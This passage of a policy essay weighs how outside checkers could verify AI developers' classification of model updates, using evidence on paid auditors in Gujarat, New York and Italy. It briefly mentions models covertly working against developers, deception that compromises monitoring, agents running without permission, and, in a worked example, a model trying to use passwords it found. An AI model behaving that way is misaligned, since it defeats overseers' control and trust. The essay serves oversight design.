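The inspection formulas assume that a reviewer who recognises an error will report it. A reviewer who depends on the firm for her next contract has a reason to keep quiet, and giving her more files to read won't change that. Device makers choose and pay Europe's notified bodies, and in Illinois AI developers will choose and pay their auditors. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from checks on factory pollution, where someone can repeat the measurement and see whether the checker told the truth.

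### Factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 factories in a new system and left the other 240 in the usual one. The new system differed in four ways:

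- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

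Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Factories in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

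Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that had not hired them. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system. This comparison kept the checker the same and changed the incentives, unlike the FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing.

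About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the usual one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the usual system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

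The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain why honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of these factories. When the regulator acted on a reading, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity over 70 per cent of the time if the reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time if it was only slightly above.

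The new system also didn't lead more factories to submit audits, and more honest auditing can't help when a factory files nothing. In both groups, roughly 30 per cent filed no report in a typical year, and the dirtiest factories may have been the most likely not to file.

### Which part of the reform did the work?

We can't tell from the experiment whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test them separately. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before the bonus for accuracy began, so the changes other than the bonus must have had some effect. When the bonus started, reported pollution at these factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports in the usual system stayed flat. The repeat visits also seem to have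 had an effect, since auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories in the usual system, where they had not previously expected any checks.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor work even if some visits were repeated as a check. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money without doing better audits. An auditor assigned at random still couldn't measure pollution properly if the fee didn't cover laboratory costs.

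The usual system already had safeguards, but they didn't prevent false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certification. An auditor who has to leave one client still needs to attract another, so rotation does little if the next client is also free to look for a lenient auditor.

### A fixed price and a free choice

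New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage that checks their car. The price is about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. They can compete by passing cars that should fail, which brings in repair work. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

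Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this means about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Cars in areas with many garages might simply have been cleaner. The researchers therefore took account of each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and the effect remained. They then looked at cases where competition should matter less:

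- Some organisations, such as police departments and electricity companies, test their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at their garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer. The rules made this easier for cars built before model year 2001. Competition raised the pass rates of these older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
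- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.

Cleaner cars would not easily explain all of these patterns. The evidence is still weaker than Gujarat's, because nobody assigned garages to locations at random, and nobody retested the cars to count false passes directly. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which is another sign of manipulation.

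In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages remained lenient despite a fixed fee and regular audits, which suggests that letting people choose their checker is a large part of the problem. The European Commission's proposed power to set notified bodies' fees would leave device makers in much the same position as New York's drivers, paying a set fee but still choosing who checks them.

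### Auditors drawn by lot

Italy changed how towns get their auditors without adding the repeat checks or bonuses used in Gujarat. Town governments used to choose their own auditors, but under a 2011 law officials draw them at random from a register of qualified people. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later.

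*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the lottery raised towns' budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because they collected more property tax. Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors were reappointed for a second term, compared with about 1 per cent afterwards. The improvement was larger in towns where the last auditor they chose had still been eligible for reappointment, which suggests that auditors had been lenient partly to keep their jobs.

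*Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found the opposite effect on reported surpluses, which fell. More towns also showed signs of financial distress. The paper concluded that the new auditors had made the accounts more honest. To test this, it compared the first digits of the figures in the accounts with the pattern that genuine figures usually follow. The match did not change across the country as a whole, but it improved in central and southern Italy.

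Both studies conclude that the lottery worked, one because surpluses rose and the other because they fell. Barone and colleagues' comparison group included towns in two autonomous regions that had not yet adopted the reform, while Vannutelli excluded such regions because they set their own budget rules. That makes Vannutelli's comparison look fairer, but neither study could check the auditors' reports against an independent measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The lottery clearly broke the ties between auditors and town halls, but its effect on the accuracy of the accounts is less certain.

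### When there is no reading to repeat

Classifying a change is more like reviewing a town's accounts than like measuring wastewater. No instrument can measure whether a slower alarm "could significantly affect" safety, and if two reviewers disagree, either may be right. Gujarat's bonus would work badly here because it would reward reviewers for agreeing with a colleague, so they would learn to give the most predictable answer.

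Repeating the review could still reveal bias, because honest disagreements should go in both directions. Suppose a reviewer chosen by the firm and one assigned by a regulator each classify the same 100 changes and disagree about 20. If the firm's reviewer chose the smaller category in about half of those cases, the rule is probably unclear. If she chose it in 18 of the 20, her dependence on the firm is a likely explanation. But the reason might also be that she knows the product better, so someone would have to read both reviewers' reasons.

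Regulators could also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, a cluster of results just below the threshold. If an AI developer must repeat its safety tests when a score rises by more than 5 per cent, a large cluster of updates at 4.9 per cent would be suspicious. Some of the developer's evidence is as easy to check as a pollution reading, since an outsider with access to both versions of the model can rerun the same test, though deciding whether the difference matters would still require judgement.

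The payer's influence may be stronger when the rule is vague, because a reviewer can then favour the client without writing anything false. As some evidence of this, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but rating a company is more like classifying a change than taking a chimney reading is.

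### Keeping the firm's money without its choice

Letting firms pay for reviews has advantages. Gujarat's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants, and a regulator's budget rarely grows as fast as the industry it oversees. A firm may also give a reviewer it trusts fuller access to its secrets, and it can hire extra help before a release instead of waiting for an official. Government inspectors are not necessarily better. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because official inspections seemed to be failing.

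| Arrangement | What the client controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays (Gujarat's usual system) | The appointment, the fee and future work | About 29% of readings falsely reported as within the limit |
| Client chooses, state fixes the fee (New York) | The choice of garage and future repair work | More passes where more garages compete |
| Lottery from a register (Italy) | Neither the appointment nor a second term | Surpluses rose according to Vannutelli and fell according to Barone and colleagues |
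| Random assignment, central pay, repeat checks and a later bonus (Gujarat's new system) | Neither the appointment nor the fee | False reports of compliance down about 80% |

Firms can pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers. A regulator could collect a fee from every firm, pool the money and assign reviewers from an approved list. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this way of raising money, because the researchers funded the pool themselves. A flat yearly fee or one based on revenue would be safer than a charge for each reported change, which would discourage reporting.

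Random assignment works less well if it sends someone who doesn't understand the product. The abstract of another version of Vannutelli's paper reports that the Italian lottery worked better where the auditors had more expertise. In a specialised field such as frontier AI, there may be few competent reviewers, and some of them may hope to work for the developers they review. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where a reviewer needs time to learn a client's business. A single three-year term, like those in Italy, would let the reviewer use that knowledge without having to please the client to keep the work.

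Repeat reviews help even when the firm still chooses its checker, and they are the only one of these safeguards that would suit company employees such as Boeing's authorized representatives. The people who repeat the review also need to be independent. Gujarat's engineering colleges were not allowed to audit the factories in the experiment, so they could not win clients there. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

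Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air. Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the organisations under review lose a power they value. In December 2019, for example, Italy's large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

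## What could an external check on model updates consist of?

Random assignment and pooled fees can make a reviewer independent, but someone still has to decide what she receives, when, and what she may stop. No frontier AI developer has announced a complete system for checking how it classifies updates, but most of the parts already exist, some in the older industries and some in work outsiders do for AI developers.

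### A register of every update

The simplest part is a register in which the developer lists every update, including those it did not re-test. Each entry would give the date, what changed, which tests the developer ran and which earlier results it reused. The checker could choose entries and ask for the supporting files, but the register alone would not let her stop an update. The FAA received a similar list every quarter from companies with an ODA.

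Developers have not always documented even prominent releases. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model at all, which a one-line register entry would have shown.

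Developers may reasonably object that models change too often for outsiders to review every update, but listing the updates is still practical. A company can generate most entries automatically from its release records, and it could group trivial edits into one weekly entry. The register's main weakness is that it may omit updates.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Outsiders can partly check the register by asking a model the same questions on different days. Language models' answers are partly random, so a difference between two answers doesn't prove that anything has changed, but a shift in the overall mix of answers suggests that something has.

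*Model Equality Testing* (2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on verifying AI services, explains the method. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the public interface, the connection through which customers use it. She then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

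MMD² = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the public sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the trusted copy answers a one-word question with "Paris" 70 per cent of the time and "Rome" 30 per cent, while the public model gives each answer half the time. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The average score is 0.58 for pairs from the trusted copy, 0.50 for pairs from the public model and 0.50 for pairs with one answer from each, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both models gave "Paris" at the same rate. Real samples also differ by chance, so the tester must check whether the result is larger than chance would normally produce.

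The Rank-based Uniformity Test, from 2025, needs only one answer per prompt from the public interface. For each prompt, the tester generates about 100 answers on her own copy of the model and ranks the public answer among them by how probable her copy makes its wording. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so if the public answers repeatedly rank near one end, the models probably differ. Her copy must give the probability of each word, but the public interface doesn't have to.

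Frontier developers usually keep their weights secret, so an outsider has no trusted copy to check the deployed model against. She can still save the model's answers in March and compare them with its answers in April. That could reveal an unannounced change, but not whether either version is the one the developer tested for safety. An auditor could check that if the developer let her run the tested version and compare its answers with the deployed model's.

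These tests don't measure how risky a change is. A harmless change to the standing instructions could alter the wording of thousands of answers and set off an alarm. Retraining that makes a model answer a few dangerous chemistry questions could leave its everyday answers almost unchanged, and a tester who used ordinary questions would miss it. She might also miss a new tool that the model doesn't need for her questions. The tests are useful for finding changes missing from a register, but someone still has to classify those changes.

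### A written reason, and a rule for doubt

A named employee could write down, explain and sign the classification of each update. The checker could then examine the explanation and accept or reject it. METR (2026), for example, reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had written down its reasoning.

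A signature also identifies the person to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor must sign the findings. The paper comes from a group led by AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers. An employee who signs for her own company is in a weaker position than an auditor, and may stop reading closely if she signs dozens of forms a week.

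The written reason should compare the update with the last fully tested version, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. The checker could then run the same tests on both. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, did something similar. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they compared an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous version and two OpenAI models. The update completed 90 per cent of the non-expert cyber tasks, more than the older version did. The developer has to keep the old version usable for such comparisons to work over a longer period.

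A time limit on re-testing is less reliable than comparing versions because the speed of progress can change. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, six months would bring roughly as much measured progress as eleven months did previously. However, a comparison will miss any danger that the original tests didn't cover.

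A rule that doubtful cases count as large would make the checker's job easier, because she would only have to establish that the company had not shown an update to be small, rather than prove that it was large. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds for AI research. Under such a rule, that doubt would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

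If capability tests are noisy, the rule is more useful but takes more work to apply. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When the tests can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one, the company must run better tests or accept a full review. But if every result is doubtful, every update will count as large and the checker will have no time for the dangerous ones.

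### Changes agreed in advance

The company and the checker can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing beforehand how to classify types of change, as device makers do with the FDA. They might agree that switching to a faster chip is a small change if the model's answers pass a predefined comparison, and that adding any tool that lets the model spend money is a large one. The checker would receive a list of conditions and could refuse to include a type of change that is too broad.

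Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits. A certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model and what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. But they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review, such as how much a model's abilities must grow.

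A company and a checker can write a list for one model without waiting for that consensus, and revise it when a case turns out badly. Other checkers could later copy the entries that worked. As with the FDA's plans, the company still decides first whether an update fits the list, so the checker should sample the updates the company says fit, as well as looking at the ones it calls borderline.

### Agreement before release

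The checker could have the power to decide how borderline updates are classified before release. She would need access to both versions of the model and the company's test results. She could then agree that the update is small, ask for particular tests or require a full assessment.

Current outside testing gives her much less power. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, using five tasks and ten business days of access through the model's interface. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final version. METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so the work gave outsiders evidence about the model but was not a check on classification.

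Requiring outside agreement could fail because reviews take too long. If a developer releases updates every few days and a review takes two weeks, the developer will press the checker to approve them without examining them properly. A narrow review may keep pace. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a second-hand summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes the UK AI Security Institute testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to non-public tools. This pace is possible partly because the testers keep working on the same question and know the system.

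Review could also delay a safety fix, which can be serious when people are already using a faulty product, as ICU Medical's infusion pumps showed. A developer should be able to release an urgent fix at once, provided that it tells the checker the same day and the checker reviews the fix within, say, a week. Returning to the last fully tested version should need no approval, unless the developer has since discovered a danger in it. The checker would have to watch how often the developer used the emergency route, because a product team in a hurry could describe almost any update as an urgent fix.

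### Auditing a sample later

A later audit would show whether the company had followed the scheme. The auditor would receive the register, the signed classifications and the test results, and could reopen individual decisions. How much she could discover would depend on her access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that they call highly uncertain:

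| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks' work, largely based on the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of mostly direct evidence, including whether the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
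| AAL-3 | Monitoring over several years, with full access to information | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Several audit teams, tamper-evident records and checks on computer hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit of classifications needs at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's account of what it did. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the two higher levels infeasible at present. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry out such audits. They therefore have an interest in the recommendation, though they are also among the people who best know what current access lacks.

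METR has piloted another kind of review that doesn't depend on how a company classifies its updates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each release, so calling an update small would not keep it out of the next review. But an update could be in use for months before that review, and the exercise covers only one kind of risk.

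Few people are qualified for this work. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. Their proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and let recent employees work on narrow technical questions. AI tools can provide limited help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

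The shortage of specialists is a reason to divide the work. An ordinary auditor can check whether the register matches the release records, whether someone signed each decision and whether the promised tests took place. The specialists could then concentrate on borderline updates.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

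Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they conceal.

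METR is in the highest of three planned tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but, like METR, can publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier need permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The researchers have similar access but not similar authority, because Anthropic chose METR, and the powers it announced cover what METR can see and publish, not whether a release goes ahead. Still, researchers working inside the company could see an update before release and ask why nobody had re-tested it, which an annual auditor can't do.

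OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the terms are narrower. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the announcements at length, sets out the work:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
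- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, and that none of it checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This matters because a wrong classification is often a failure to follow such a commitment. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The point about standards is fair, but OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to add a question to the agreements, such as whether it had re-tested the updates that its own framework required it to re-test.

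### Keeping secrets from rivals, or from readers

Developers reasonably worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows it, but METR still disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR.

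Secrecy can also make a published finding hard to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

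McCandlish's argument is strong for a report on how a company speeds up its research, but much weaker for one on how it classifies updates. The public version would need only the date of each update, its category, whether the checker agreed and what happened if she didn't. Few of those facts would help a competitor train a better model. The company's board and a regulator could receive the full reasoning.

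### Staff who disagree

The people most likely to know that a classification is wrong work for the company. A protected channel would let them tell the checker directly, who could then open the file and test their claim. The channel fails when employees think they will lose their jobs for speaking up.

OpenAI has tried to reduce that fear before. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But under the new agreement with Apollo, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. The evaluators can ask to talk to more people, but an employee with a complaint about her manager may not want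 the company to hear of it first.

Apollo also needs either independent proof or OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish what employees reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring proof is sensible, since an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. In a classification dispute, the checker could often get that proof by running the missing test herself.

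Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That is a better starting point, but employees would still need protection if what they said embarrassed the company.

### A consequence for wrong answers

A checker who can only publish her disagreement relies on embarrassment to change the company's behaviour. The company could be fined, but it would fit the scheme more naturally to make it withdraw the update and run the tests it skipped, or to take away its right to classify that type of change for a year. EASA's classification privilege for aircraft firms is based on a similar idea.

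The company shouldn't gain by withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. If a company did this in a dispute about an update, the checker would treat the update as large.

The consequence should also depend on how the error came to light. If a company that corrects its own honest mistake faces the same penalty as one that hid an update, employees will have little reason to report doubts. But if a company can always avoid the penalty by admitting an error just before it is caught, it has little reason to admit the error sooner.

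### Same weights, new tools, longer runs

Suppose a developer gave one of its models a full round of safety tests in March, when the model could search the web and work on a task for up to an hour. In September, the developer wants to let it write and run programs on rented computers for up to 24 hours at a time. The weights haven't changed, so the product team describes the update as a new feature.

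The register requires an entry for any new tool or longer time limit, so an engineer files one. If she hadn't, a statistical test of the public interface would probably have missed the update, because the model still answers ordinary questions the same way. An embedded evaluator or the company's release records would have been more likely to reveal it.

A named safety manager writes the first classification, calling the update small because the model has learned nothing new. But the list agreed in advance covers only tools that read information and tasks of up to two hours, and the update exceeds both limits. The company must therefore send the case to an outside checker assigned by a regulator. The checker has five working days to reply.

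The checker has good reason to worry about the longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model showed failures that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. The update in this example involves no new training, but it also gives the model more time to go wrong.

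The checker accepts the March results on what the model knows about biology without tools, because neither the weights nor those test conditions have changed. She asks for new tests of computer hacking and of the model's behaviour on long tasks, comparing the March and September settings side by side.

The model solves 22 of 100 hacking tasks with the March settings and 31 with the new ones. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −3 to +21 if we treat the two results as independent samples. The safety manager points out that the difference could be due to chance. The checker replies that it could also be a large improvement, and under the rule for doubt the update counts as large unless the company can show otherwise.

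The company runs 400 tasks and gets the same percentages. The interval is now about 3 to 15 points, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The whole interval is above the agreed limit of 2 points for a small change, so the update counts as large. The extra tests took several days and gave a result unfavorable to the company, but they could also have shown that the update was harmless.

Meanwhile, an engineer uses the protected channel to tell the checker that the tests of long tasks stopped after two hours, although customers will be able to run tasks for 24. The checker asks for the logs, confirms this and has the company repeat the tests at full length. In a few runs, the model tries to use passwords it has found on the rented computers. The company blocks its access to the passwords, cuts the task limit to eight hours and tests again. The checker agrees to the release about a month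 after the engineer filed the entry.

Two weeks later, the company finds that some users can get around the block. It doesn't have to wait for the checker before fixing the fault, so it releases a fix that afternoon and notifies her. She reviews it the following week.

The September settings become the new baseline for the tools and abilities that the company re-tested. If the company later raises the limit from eight hours to nine, then ten, then twelve, it must compare each new limit with the eight-hour baseline. An auditor who samples the register the following year can check whether the company did this. If she finds that it classified the change to twelve hours as small without making the comparison, the company must go back to eight hours, run the tests and let the outside checker classify all its changes to tools and time limits for the next year.

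The scheme delayed a product by a month, and a competitor without a checker might have launched first. The scheme also didn't prove the update was safe. The company and the checker could both have missed a failure that appears once in ten thousand long tasks, because it would probably not show up in a few hundred test runs.
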